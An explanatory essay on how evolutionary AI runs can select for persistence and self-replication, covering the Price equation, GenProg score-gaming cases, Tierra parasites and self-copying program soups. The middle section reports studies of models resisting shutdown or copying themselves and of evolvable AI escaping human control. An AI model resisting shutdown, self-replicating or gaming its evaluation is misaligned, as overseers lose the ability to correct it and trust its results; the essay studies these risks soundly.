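# Selection for persistence and self-replication inside evolutionary AI runs

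## How an evolutionary run works and what it can end up favouring

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that apply a simple version of natural selection to programs, designs or models. A computer holds a population of possible solutions and repeatedly makes altered copies of some, tests the results, keeps some and deletes the rest. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace the idea to the 1950s and its first implementations to the 1960s, when groups in the United States and Germany separately developed three versions. A later search designed an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, call the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space. More recent searches evolve language-model prompts or whole AI agents (programs in which a language model uses tools and takes actions).

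People set up an evolutionary search to find candidates that do a task well, but the candidates that spread are the ones the search keeps and copies. The two groups usually overlap heavily, because the search keeps candidates that test well. Where they differ, selection can favour a trait merely because candidates with it stay in the population longer or leave more copies. In some systems, that trait can be a program's ability to copy itself.

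### The loop

A run is one execution of an evolutionary search, from the first population to the last, and each member of the population is a candidate. For example, the candidates might be ten small programs whose task is to sort a list of numbers.

The run starts with ten randomly generated programs. It tries each one on 20 test lists and scores it by how many come back in the right order. Five times, it picks a parent by drawing two different programs at random and taking the one with the higher score, then copies the parent and makes a random change in the copy. This way of picking parents is called tournament selection, and it was the most widely used method when Eiben and Schoenauer wrote. The run scores the five new programs, pools them with the ten old ones, keeps the best ten of the 15 and deletes the others. Further rounds follow until some program sorts all 20 lists or the computing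 budget runs out.

A run uses the score in two steps. A parent-selection rule decides which candidates to vary next, and a retention rule decides which ones stay. Eiben and Schoenauer note an essential difference: a run can pick the same parent many times in one round, whereas at the retention step a candidate either stays or is permanently removed. In the example, if no scores tie, the top program has a 9/45, or one in five, chance of being picked in each draw, so it has one child per round on average. The fifth-ranked program has a one in nine chance in each draw. The bottom program is never picked as a parent, though it may stay in the population for a while if the children are worse.

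Small differences in the retention rule change how long anything can last. When old and new candidates compete for the same places, a strong program can stay in the population for the whole run. When only the new ones go forward, every candidate lasts a single round, and only a lineage, meaning a candidate together with its line of ancestors or descendants, can endure. Other runs keep an archive of past candidates and draw parents from it. The rule for choosing parents can also determine which candidates are retained. Eiben and Smith give an example with 100 models in which 50 become parents, with chances proportional to their scores, and the next generation consists of those 50 parents and their 50 children. One weighted draw therefore decides both which models reproduce and which remain for another round.

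### Objective, score and copies

The designer's objective in the example is a program that sorts lists, and the score can be a poor measure of how well a program does that. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such failures. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, on a sorting program with a bug. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order.

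More computing does not close this kind of gap. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a theoretical study of evolution in AI, finds that when the evaluation target is wrong, extra search can speed up adaptation towards that target without correcting the error. Better tests do help, as in an experiment by Hillis that Taylor describes in *Creativity in Evolution*. It evolved sorting programs alongside the test lists, which earned their own score by making the programs fail. The resulting programs were better and faster than those evolved with a fixed set of tests.

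Besides the gap between what the designer wants and what the score measures, there is a gap between the score and realized fitness. Realized fitness is the number of copies a candidate leaves in the next step, including altered copies (its children) and the candidate itself if the run keeps it. People who write evolutionary algorithms generally use "fitness" to mean the score instead. Eiben and Smith explain that in nature an observer counts fitness after selection has happened, while in an algorithm fitness is a number fixed beforehand that drives selection. But a run of an algorithm has both the score the designer defined and a tally of how many copies each candidate left, which anyone can make afterwards from the logs. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, makes the same distinction for populations of AI agents, arguing that a developer can influence reproductive success through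 a score, a reward or a weighting of parents, but that it ultimately depends on which descendants actually persist and reproduce.

Two programs in the example might both score 14. One stays and places a child in the next round, so its realized fitness is 2. The other stays but never wins a draw, so its realized fitness is 1. That difference is due to luck and evens out over many rounds, but other differences do not. Suppose all ten programs have reached 14 and the run breaks ties at random. Five have code that tolerates random changes well, and four in five of their children still score 14. The other five have brittle code, and only one in five of their children still scores 14. Each program produces half a child per round on average. Before the run cuts the population back to ten, a tolerant program therefore accounts for an average of 1.4 programs that score 14 (itself and 0.4 of a child),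 and a brittle one for 1.1. After the cut, their realized fitnesses are about 1.12 and 0.88. If the children inherit the tolerance or brittleness, ten rounds at those rates would turn an even split into a ratio of about 11 to 1, although chance would often disrupt this trend in such a small population.

No program in that story became better at sorting. The selection for being kept or copied that remains when scores are equal is persistence pressure, and here it comes entirely from how well a program's code withstands alteration. The score has no force of its own, in other words. It acts only through the rules for keeping and copying, and when it stops separating the candidates, whatever else affects those rules takes over. Another GenProg story from Lehman and colleagues shows how suddenly that can happen. The score in that experiment compared each program's output with target files, and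 one program deleted the files when it ran. The test then awarded perfect scores to that program and to all its peers. A retention rule that ranks by score has nothing left to rank by at that point. (The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, gives a way to separate the part of a trait's change that comes from selection from the part that comes from imperfect inheritance.)

### Three kinds of run

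Persistence means staying in the population or archive from one step to the next. It requires no special ability, and a good sorting program can persist for hundreds of rounds without any code for copying itself. Self-replication means that the candidate's own code does the copying, and a candidate that can do this may still be short-lived. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) reports that in Tierra, a system in which short programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory, most programs at first made only one copy before dying once the memory had filled. What a run rewards depends a good deal on what does the copying.

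In most engineering uses, including the sorting example, GenProg and the evolution of prompts, the run copies the candidates. Ray describes the candidates in such systems as data structures with no mechanism for replication, which the simulator copies if they survive selection. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals mate. Changing the score during the run makes little difference. The tests in Hillis's experiment kept changing, but Taylor still groups it with the systems whose game is set from outside, since neither the programs nor the lists could develop a different one.

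In Tierra and related systems, the candidates copy themselves and nobody supplies a score. Programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves successfully become common. Fitness is therefore endogenous, meaning that the candidates' own success at surviving and copying determines it. Taylor explains what difference this makes, using John von Neumann's mid-century analysis of self-reproducing machines. If the surroundings do the copying, then, other things being equal, all candidates reproduce equally well, and selection needs some other property to act on. If candidates pass on their own copying routine, a random change can damage it. By the same reasoning, a change can improve it, so selection can build up skill at copying. A sorting program in the ten-program run would gain nothing from a copying routine unless it could write to the place where the run stores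 its population.

In a newer kind of run, agents write their own successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent that can program can also rewrite scaffolds, including its own. Ren and colleagues date concrete algorithms for systems that generate and evaluate modified descendants of themselves to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987. A current example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to Cadotte, its descendants inherit modifications, and a weight set by the developer helps determine which of them become parents. The agent supplies the variation, which came from blind chance in the sorting example, while the developer's rules still govern much of what happens to the resulting agents.

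Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem case reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepted the danger of uncontrolled evolution but thought they had overstated how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered in part that breeding can go wrong too, because evaluators of complex systems can only test behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. That seems right, but a score's failure to capture the objective does not by itself show that a breeder's run rewards survival.

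The boundary between breeding and ecosystem is also blurry. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) proposed populations of physical robots or cells with no central loop. The individuals would control their own reproduction, and a task score might act alongside environmental pressures. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the breeder/ecosystem distinction useful but say it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

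### Survival without a wish to survive

Resistant bacteria can survive antibiotic treatment and seed later infections without wanting to live any more than other bacteria do. The same is true of the change-tolerant sorting programs, which have no representation of themselves, the run or deletion. Lehman and colleagues make the general point that evolution lacks foresight and intention. The fact that a trait's carriers leave more copies is enough to explain why it spreads.

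Writing about AI usually uses "self-preservation" in a different sense. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) applies the term to agents that resist deactivation or try to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behaviour to instrumental convergence, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal does better at it by remaining in operation. Chin denies that a survival instinct is involved, but the account still requires a system that pursues goals and has some awareness of its situation. Experimenters look for this behaviour in a single model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, discusses a test of 16 major models in crisis scenarios where they faced shutdown. Models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenarios made harmful action the only way to keep pursuing the goal, so they may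 have elicited ordinary problem-solving. The review concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios triggered.

In an evolutionary run, self-preservation is primarily an effect of selection. A trait is self-preserving in this sense if it makes the run more likely to keep or copy the candidates that have it, whatever their internal workings. A motive to survive is one possible trait of this kind, and if the candidates are capable agents, it could in principle spread like any other. That motive could also be present from the start because of instrumental convergence or the underlying model's training, rather than selection. So an agent's resistance to deletion is not yet evidence that the run selected for it. Similarly, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without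 explicit prompting, but say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Every run favours survivors in a trivial sense, because its population consists of whatever survived. Designs differ in whether they also reward survival itself, over and above the score. Some do so deliberately. *Survival is the Only Reward*, a January 2026 proposal for agents that train themselves, uses storage space as its selection signal, on the grounds that an agent can fill the space with copies of itself or of its training data and so last longer. The ten sorting programs ran under a nearly opposite design, with a task, an outside score and a loop that did all the copying. Even there, the programs that withstood change gained on the ones that did not.

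## How to calculate what a run really selects for

The change-tolerant sorting programs spread because more of their children survived selection. A trait can also spread because the run keeps its carriers for longer, even if they have fewer children. To compare the two routes, we can write a candidate's realized fitness as w = s + b, where s is the chance that the run keeps the candidate for the next step and b is the expected number of its offspring in the next population. Offspring that the run deletes immediately do not count towards b.

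In the sorting example, s is 0.8 for both kinds of program after the cut, while b is 0.32 for the tolerant programs and 0.08 for the brittle ones, so the difference between them comes entirely from births.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that links realized fitness to the change in the average of any measurable trait. The trait can be a program's length, its score, or a label such as 1 for tolerant code and 0 for brittle code. A candidate with trait value z leaves w copies, whose average trait value is z + Δz. If the copies all match the original, Δz is zero. E denotes an average over the current population. The derivation takes three steps.

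1. The average in the next population is the total trait value of all the copies divided by the number of copies. That is E(wz)/E(w) + E(wΔz)/E(w).
2. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. So E(wz) equals Cov(w, z) + E(w)E(z), and E(wz)/E(w) equals Cov(w, z)/E(w) + E(z).
3. Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves the change:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/E(w) + E(wΔz)/E(w)

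The first term is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term accounts for copies that differ from the original, usually because of mutation. In the sorting example, the covariance is 0.06, E(w) is 1 and copies inherit their parent's type, so the share of tolerant programs rises from 50% to 56% in one round.

Biologists often leave survival and reproduction together in the first term, as in *Derivation of the Price equation*, a supplement to a zoology article. But since w = s + b, Cov(w, z) is simply Cov(s, z) + Cov(b, z). The second term also gets simpler, because a candidate that the run keeps normally goes forward unchanged. If d is the average difference between a candidate's offspring and the candidate itself, then:

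change in mean z = [Cov(s, z) + Cov(b, z) + E(bd)]/E(w)

(An agent that builds up memories from one round to the next would need a further term, since it changes while it persists.)

The equation holds over any period of time. It requires only a mapping between two sets, and it is a mathematical identity with no empirical content of its own (Bourrat 2023, *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*). It therefore cannot show why a trait covaries with realized fitness, and in a single round the reason may be luck. The total change can also be divided in more than one way. Bourrat prefers a version in which the selection term is the product of a trait's heritability, its variance and the slope of fitness against it, because the second term in Price's version mixes fitness with inheritance. The two versions give the same total but can attribute different amounts of it to selection, so a comparison between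 runs should use the same version for each.

### How a lower score can win

Suppose a run has two types of candidate, A and B, and each child has the same type as its parent. The run chooses parents by score, but it keeps more of the Bs, perhaps because a rule for its archive favours another feature they have.

| Type | Score | Chance that the run keeps it (s) | Expected offspring (b) | Realized fitness (w) |
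|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The ratio of Bs to As grows by a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, per generation. If B starts at 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99 and has to grow 99-fold for B to reach half. That takes ln 99/ln 1.18, or about 28 generations. Meanwhile the average score falls from 0.599 to 0.55, and it keeps falling towards 0.5.

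Both types leave more than one copy per step, so a run with a fixed number of places has to delete the surplus. If it deletes at random, both types lose the same proportion and B gains just as fast. While B is rare, though, it can die out by chance. This happens a little over half the time in a population of 100 that starts with one B and has Poisson-distributed offspring numbers.

The split equation shows where B's gain comes from. In the first generation, survival adds 0.27 percentage points to B's share and births subtract 0.09, so that share rises from 1% to 1.18%. The choice of parents, taken alone, favours A in every generation.

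Survival also protects a trait from mutation. Suppose some of B's children mutate into As. While B is rare, it still spreads as long as fewer than 40% of its children mutate this way, because mutation doesn't affect the 0.8 copies that come from survival. If all 1.3 copies came from births, losing about 15% of them to mutation would be enough to stop B from spreading.

The right comparison for measuring persistence pressure on B is type C, which also scores 0.5 and which the run keeps no more often than it keeps A. B leaves 0.3 more copies per step than C, and that difference is the persistence pressure in favour of B's extra feature. A's higher score gives it only 0.1 more copies per step than C, so B beats A.

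For a whole population, the calculation starts by sorting the candidates into groups with equal scores. Cov(w, z) is then the average covariance inside the groups plus the covariance between the groups' averages. The first part, divided by E(w), is the persistence pressure on the trait. Nobody could measure it in a population of only As and Bs, because no group would contain both types. Exact ties are also rare in the logs of real runs, so an analyst has to group similar scores or fit a statistical model. A positive result can be welcome, since persistence pressure might favour a trait that the designer would have wanted but the score didn't measure, such as well-organised code.

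### Uses in evolutionary computation

Researchers have applied the equation to evolutionary algorithms since at least the 1990s. Langdon and Poli used it in 2002 to track how often basic building blocks appeared in evolving programs and to diagnose why some runs did poorly. *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation* (Bassett, Potter and De Jong, 2004) used a version with a separate term for each way of altering candidates. The test problem was to find the highest point of a mathematical landscape with 30 variables and a second-best peak far from the best one. In each generation, 500 parents produced 1,000 children and no parent could go forward to the next generation, so s was zero throughout.

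They compared two kinds of mutation over 100 runs each. In the runs with the kind that reached the optimum faster, mutation and crossover (combining parts of two parents) had almost no effect on the average score, and selection seemed to account for all the improvement. But the effects of crossover varied widely from child to child. Crossover occasionally produced exceptional candidates, which selection then picked out, and its near-zero average effect had hidden this.

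In *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, the same researchers studied algorithms that select by choosing which candidates to keep rather than which ones become parents. They note that Price's equation works with averages, while people who run these algorithms usually want the best candidate. With survival selection, the same calculation describes the upper tail of the population, because the cut removes the low scorers before the average is taken. This work helps to explain how a run reaches good scores. Finding persistence pressure requires setting z to something other than the score, as Langdon and Poli did.

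Selecting which individuals survive can have a different effect from selecting which become parents, even when both use the same score. In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) evolved populations of 20 players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They ran 30 simulations for each of nine combinations of selection rules. Cooperation consistently emerged under the four combinations that kept only the top scorers, including one that chose parents at random. It failed to dominate when survival was random, even if the top scorers became the parents. But random survival also discards good players, so these combinations differed in the overall strength of selection as well as in the stage at which it acted.

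### Selection among things that do not reproduce

Philosophers of biology have long argued about the extreme case in which b is zero for everything and only s varies. The biologist Leigh Van Valen gave the example of a beach. As granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay while the quartz grains last, so the average resistance of the remaining grains rises even though no grain has offspring.

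In *From survivors to replicators*, Bourrat (2013) argues that this is a weak form of natural selection and builds on it in a series of simulations. The first has 5,000 entities with fixed survival rates drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. By the Price equation, the average survival rate should rise from 0.495 to 0.66 in one round and to about 0.91 after ten. But only around 411 entities should be left by then, and Bourrat's population soon died out.

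In the second simulation, one entity could produce others, but they did not inherit the ability, and the population still went extinct after about 700 steps. When up to 20% of the offspring could inherit it, the population recovered to full size by about step 100. But the entities with the highest survival rate levelled off at around 5% of the total, because offspring got their survival rates at random. Once offspring inherited their parent's rate, the longest-lived type quickly took over.

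An ordinary AI run already has inheritance, which the early simulations lacked, so a feature that makes the run keep a candidate longer can spread immediately, as B's did. In a further simulation, Bourrat let the reliability of inheritance mutate, and it rose to nearly perfect over roughly 100,000 steps. This suggests that selection among entities that only persist can lead to full reproduction if a little copying gets started.

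The main objection to calling the beach a case of natural selection is that it creates nothing new. The philosopher Samir Okasha holds that selection is interesting, and leads to adaptations, only among things that reproduce. Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, considers it very artificial to extend selection to things that don't. Bourrat replies that artificiality is a weak argument against a general account, but accepts most of Okasha's point. Complex adaptations are possible in principle without reproduction, but they need a series of lucky changes in the same entity.

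Copying can make a trait that needs two changes in sequence much more likely to appear. Suppose each candidate with the first change has a one in 1,000 chance per round of getting the second. If one candidate in 100 has the first change and never gets copied, the chance stays at one in 1,000 per round for as long as that candidate lasts. Once copying has spread the first change to all 100, the chance that at least one of them gets the second is nearly one in ten per round. Sorting by survival alone can pick out a durable candidate that already exists, but it is a very poor way to build an elaborate means of survival. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) also examines attempts to drop the requirement of reproduction, and reworks the standard conditions for natural selection.

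Much of this debate concerns the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its surroundings form a planetary system that generally stays favourable to life. There is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist and an early critic of the hypothesis, has more recently tried to give it a Darwinian basis in selection by survival. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who support the hypothesis, object in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that the simplest form of this selection, in which survivors have properties that let them survive, is almost a tautology. They find it useful as a null model and think it gains real explanatory power if the things that persist also change. It seems irrelevant to them whether it counts as Darwinian. The label also matters little in an AI run, since it doesn't change how s affects the numbers.

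Boyle et al. (2025) argue that selection for persistence is a coherent idea, using a model of non-replicating patterns of interaction between life and its environment. Their evidence for such selection is a strong covariance between a pattern's internal properties and its effects on the climate, which they compare to the covariance between traits and fitness. They concede that local natural selection will often favour organisms that eventually destabilise the larger system.

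Bourrat adds that whether a change counts as selection depends on the level of description. With a single planet there is no variation, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. But suppose the planet is divided into four ecosystems, one pale and three dark, and the pale one expands as a dark one dies out. The planet's average reflectivity rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and at this level the whole change is selection. Similarly, what looks like a change inside one persistent AI agent could be selection among its stored skills or memories.

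### Stability-driven assembly

In a case between the beach and ordinary reproduction, things do not copy themselves but serve as raw material for new things. *How Information Evolves* (Adler, 2026) models this case and calls it stability-driven assembly. The simplest version starts with the letters A, B and C. Every string has a fixed lifetime: 100 generations for ABCABA, 50 for ABA and ABC, 30 for AB and BC, and one for everything else. Each generation, the program removes expired strings, adds fresh letters, then makes 100 random draws of two items and joins each pair into a new string.

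Each item in the pool is equally likely to be drawn. But long-lived strings accumulate, so the program draws them more often and builds more new strings from them. Adler splits the resulting change into two parts that resemble s and b. A string's existing share shrinks each generation by one over its average remaining lifetime, and new copies appear whenever a pair of other items happens to form it.

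When every lifetime was set to one generation, the population stayed spread almost evenly over many short strings, but with unequal lifetimes a few durable strings dominated. The population's entropy, which measures how evenly it is spread, fell from about 6 bits to about 4, which is like going from 64 equally common strings to 16. It fell to about 3 bits when the program recombined pieces of strings instead of joining whole ones.

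Adler also ran a chemical version for 1,000 generations, using molecular fragments and lifetimes estimated from their structure. The number of distinct compounds rose above 200 and then dropped to about 50, and by the end one compound made up roughly half the population. Adler concludes that differences in persistence are enough for an evolutionary search with no fitness function.

The simulations show that lasting longer can lead to being used more often, without any score. They are weaker evidence that this process finds complex things unaided. Adler chose the lifetimes in the letter version by hand, and the table includes durable intermediate steps toward the most durable string. That string is made from ABC and ABA, which are also on the list and can each form from AB and a single letter. The chemical lifetimes come from a rough formula, and Adler leaves statistics over multiple runs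 to future work.

An AI run that draws parents from an archive can have the same feedback, and its retention rule determines the candidates' lifetimes. In the earlier example, a type A candidate stays for two steps on average and a type B candidate for five, including the step in which each first appears. A has more offspring per step, but B has more over its lifetime, with an average of 2.5 compared with 1.2 for A.

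## Populations of programs that copy themselves

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs copy themselves, whereas a run with an archive can reward durability but still makes every copy itself. The number of copies a Tierra program leaves depends on how quickly it copies itself (b, in the notation above) and how long it stays in memory (s). Ray set no score, but he had to decide how to share out processor time and which programs to remove when memory filled up, and those decisions strongly influenced what evolved.

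### How Tierra works

Ray ran the programs on a simulated computer, Tierra, partly as a safety measure. Tierra has its own machine language of 32 instructions. Ray kept the language small because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. The memory, which Ray called the soup, held about 60,000 instructions in most of the early runs. Each program has its own block of memory and its own simulated processor. A program can write only in its own block and in one other that it requests for a child, but it can read and run the code in any other program's block.

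Ray started each run with one hand-written program, the ancestor. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end. A marker is a pattern of four do-nothing instructions, each of which counts as a 0 or a 1.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It requests a free block of that length.
4. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
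5. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the child a processor and ends the parent's right to write in the child's block.

The processor has to execute 839 instructions for the first copy and 813 for each later one, since the parent only measures itself once.

A routine that Ray called the slicer cycles through the programs, running each for a short slice of time. After about 400,000 instructions in total, some 375 programs fill 80% of the memory, and a second routine, the reaper, starts to remove programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so older ones are generally removed first. However, a program usually moves up one place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and down one place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that often fail. The reaper frees the memory of a program it removes without erasing the code there.

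Random changes come from three sources. Background mutation flips about one bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's children have a copying error. Instructions also sometimes give slightly wrong results, for example by adding two instead of one.

### Parasites, resistance and shorter programs

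Programs that cannot copy themselves typically appeared within the first few million instructions. The standard example is 45 instructions long and can result from a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation changes the 1100 to 1110, the program stops measuring itself too early and gets a length of 45. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, so its child has no copying routine.

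The child can still reproduce if a complete program is nearby. When it calls a routine marked 1100, the simulated computer searches the surrounding memory, generally up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and runs the copying routine in the neighbour's block. Ray called such programs parasites. They do not damage their hosts directly, but they compete with them for space and have much less code to copy. When hosts are scarce, most of the parasites' calls fail, each failure counts as an error, and the reaper removes the parasites sooner. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

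Some 79-instruction programs were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. The 79-instruction programs dominated some runs for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Ray tried 14 other 51-instruction variants against the resistant host, and none could invade.

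Programs that exploited the parasites evolved later. When a parasite's processor entered their copying routine, it never returned to the parasite and copied the host instead. These programs drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. The next programs to spread had 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions appeared between them and took control of their processors.

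The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or around 17 hours at the speed of Ray's larger computers. It is well documented, but according to Ray (1998), in *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator*, only one run had been analyzed in enough detail to reconstruct it. So there is good evidence that parasites arise readily in Tierra, but much less evidence about how often the later steps follow in that order.

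Copying also became more efficient. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a 22-instruction program that appeared about 438 million instructions into its run. It could copy itself unaided in 146 processor steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. In other runs with the same settings, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long the runs continued. Those programs had apparently reached designs that no small change could improve.

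### Ray's rules and what they favoured

Short programs did well in those runs partly because of how Ray allotted processor time. If every program gets 25 steps per turn, as in the manual's sample settings, the ancestor needs 34 turns to make its first copy and the 22-instruction program needs six. If each program instead gets one step per turn for each instruction in its block, the ancestor needs about 10.5 turns and the short program about 6.6, so the short program loses most of its advantage.

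Ray controlled whether selection favoured small or large programs with one number, the power to which the slicer raises a program's size when it sets the length of its turn. When the setting favoured small programs, they shrank and parasites multiplied. When it favoured large ones, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, though in one run they passed 23,000. Under the neutral setting, program lengths stayed in the eighties while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions.

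The neutral setting also had a loophole, because Tierra measured a program's size by the block it owned, not by the code inside. After 15 billion instructions in one run, Ray found a program with 36 instructions of code that requested a block of 72 for each child. It did this with one extra instruction, which doubled its measured length just before it requested the block. The children therefore got twice as much processor time as the length of their code warranted. The trick made copying less efficient, since the program had to count down twice for every instruction it copied, which took six steps instead of five. But with double the processor time, the program copied as fast as if each instruction took only three steps.

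Selection here clearly favored a trait that helps a program under the rules of the run without making it better at the activity the rules were meant to support. A later setting seems to close the loophole. The manual's sample settings require a parent to fill at least 70% of a child's block before it can divide, and this program filled half.

The reaper's error rule affects lifespan, the other half of realized fitness. It extends the lives of programs that make few errors, whether or not they copy quickly, and shortens the lives of parasites that can't find a host. An error is whatever Ray's instruction set flags as one. According to the manual, the reaper can also choose programs at random from the top part of the queue, remove the oldest program near where a parent is trying to place its child, or clear a fixed share of memory in periodic disturbances. If the reaper removes the oldest nearby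 program, making few errors should protect a program much less, and copying early should matter more.

The choice of mutation rate also affected which programs survived. When half or more of the programs mutated in each generation, the population often died out. Mutating one in four gave the fastest improvement without that risk. Different kinds of program coexisted best at lower rates, around one in eight or one in 16.

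### Whether a score limits evolution

Ray deliberately left out a fitness score. He argued that a designer has to fix the selection criteria in advance if the simulator does the copying, but that when programs copy themselves, each new kind can change what helps the others reproduce. For example, resistance to parasites did not help the ancestor but became valuable once parasites appeared. Ray therefore held that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, and called simulations with fixed fitness functions "dead ended, not alive".

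Ray acknowledged a drawback by quoting the theorist Peter Cariani, who held that devices that set their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes because their criteria might well diverge from ours. This was true of Tierra, whose programs Ray described as "wild" algorithms that do no useful work. The programs are still subject to a fixed criterion. Ray (1995) wrote in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* that evolution "never escapes from its ultimate imperative: self-replication". The means of reproducing can in principle change without limit, but a program that neither copies itself nor gets other programs to copy it disappears.

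The main reply to Ray is that Tierra, too, stopped producing much that was new. The runs that got stuck at 22, 27 or 30 instructions are one sign of this. In 1997 Mark Bedau and colleagues studied Evita, a simpler system of the same type, and concluded that such systems lack the open-ended pattern of evolution seen in the history of life. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierran programs and did not find that it grew.

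Ray had some evidence on the other side. Long quiet periods sometimes ended in bursts of change, so a run that looks finished may not be. The 36-instruction program also had a more intricate copying loop than the ancestor, in less than half the space. It copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop, but this was still just a better way of copying. The results support a weaker claim than Ray's, which is that without a score, new kinds of selection can arise from the candidates' effects on one another, at least for a while. They don't show that removing the score is enough to keep evolution producing new things.

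### Programs that began to copy themselves unaided

Ray wrote the ancestor program by hand, and the designers of Avida, a later system that also rewards programs for performing tasks, wrote theirs by hand too. Several earlier systems had already provided partial answers to the separate question of whether self-copying can arise from code that nobody designed to copy itself.

In Walter Fontana's AlChemy (short for "algorithmic chemistry"), from 1990, the candidates were mathematical functions that took other functions as input. When two functions met, one was applied to the other to produce a third, and the system removed one function to keep the number constant. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Applying one identity function to another therefore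 produces a third. The identity function was prohibited in some experiments because this simple way of spreading crowded out everything else.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search and then evolved them further. In Coreworld, a shared-memory system from around the same time as Tierra, replicators only two instructions long often took over. A more complex replicator that the researchers added died out because its copying introduced too many errors. A. N. Pargellis reported in 1996 that replicators arose either directly from random starting code or through mutations in imperfect replicators that the random code had produced.

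Agüera y Arcas and colleagues studied this transition in several programming languages. Their main system is a digital soup, a population of short programs that run on, and can overwrite, one another's memory. It contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, filled with random values. The language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or control loops.

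In each round, or epoch, the system does the following:

1. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a single strip of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the strip from the left until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters. The instructions can change any part of the strip, including themselves.
3. It cuts the strip in half and returns both halves to the soup.

The number of programs never changes, so a program can gain a copy only by overwriting another. There is no score, no reaper and no separate birth step. The default settings include a low rate of random mutation (0.024%).

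In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. A few runs changed almost immediately. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared after 2,354 epochs. Once a replicator starts copying itself, takeover is fast because the number of copies can double each round, and 17 doublings turn one program into 131,072. When programs could interact only with near neighbours on a grid, replicators spread as a wave, and takeover time grew with the grid's side length.

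The team detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the soup, because thousands of copies of the same program compress far better than random bytes. This method detects a replicator only after it has spread, a limitation that became important later.

Several controls tested where the replicators came from:

| Type of run | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | about 40% |
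| No mutation, and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Standard, but stopped early | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Stopped early, with one hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that few soups contained a viable replicator from the start. If one in five replicators takes over, as the last row suggests, three takeovers in 1,000 soups would mean that about 15 had a replicator early on. The runs without mutation show that replicators can also arise without random changes from outside. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

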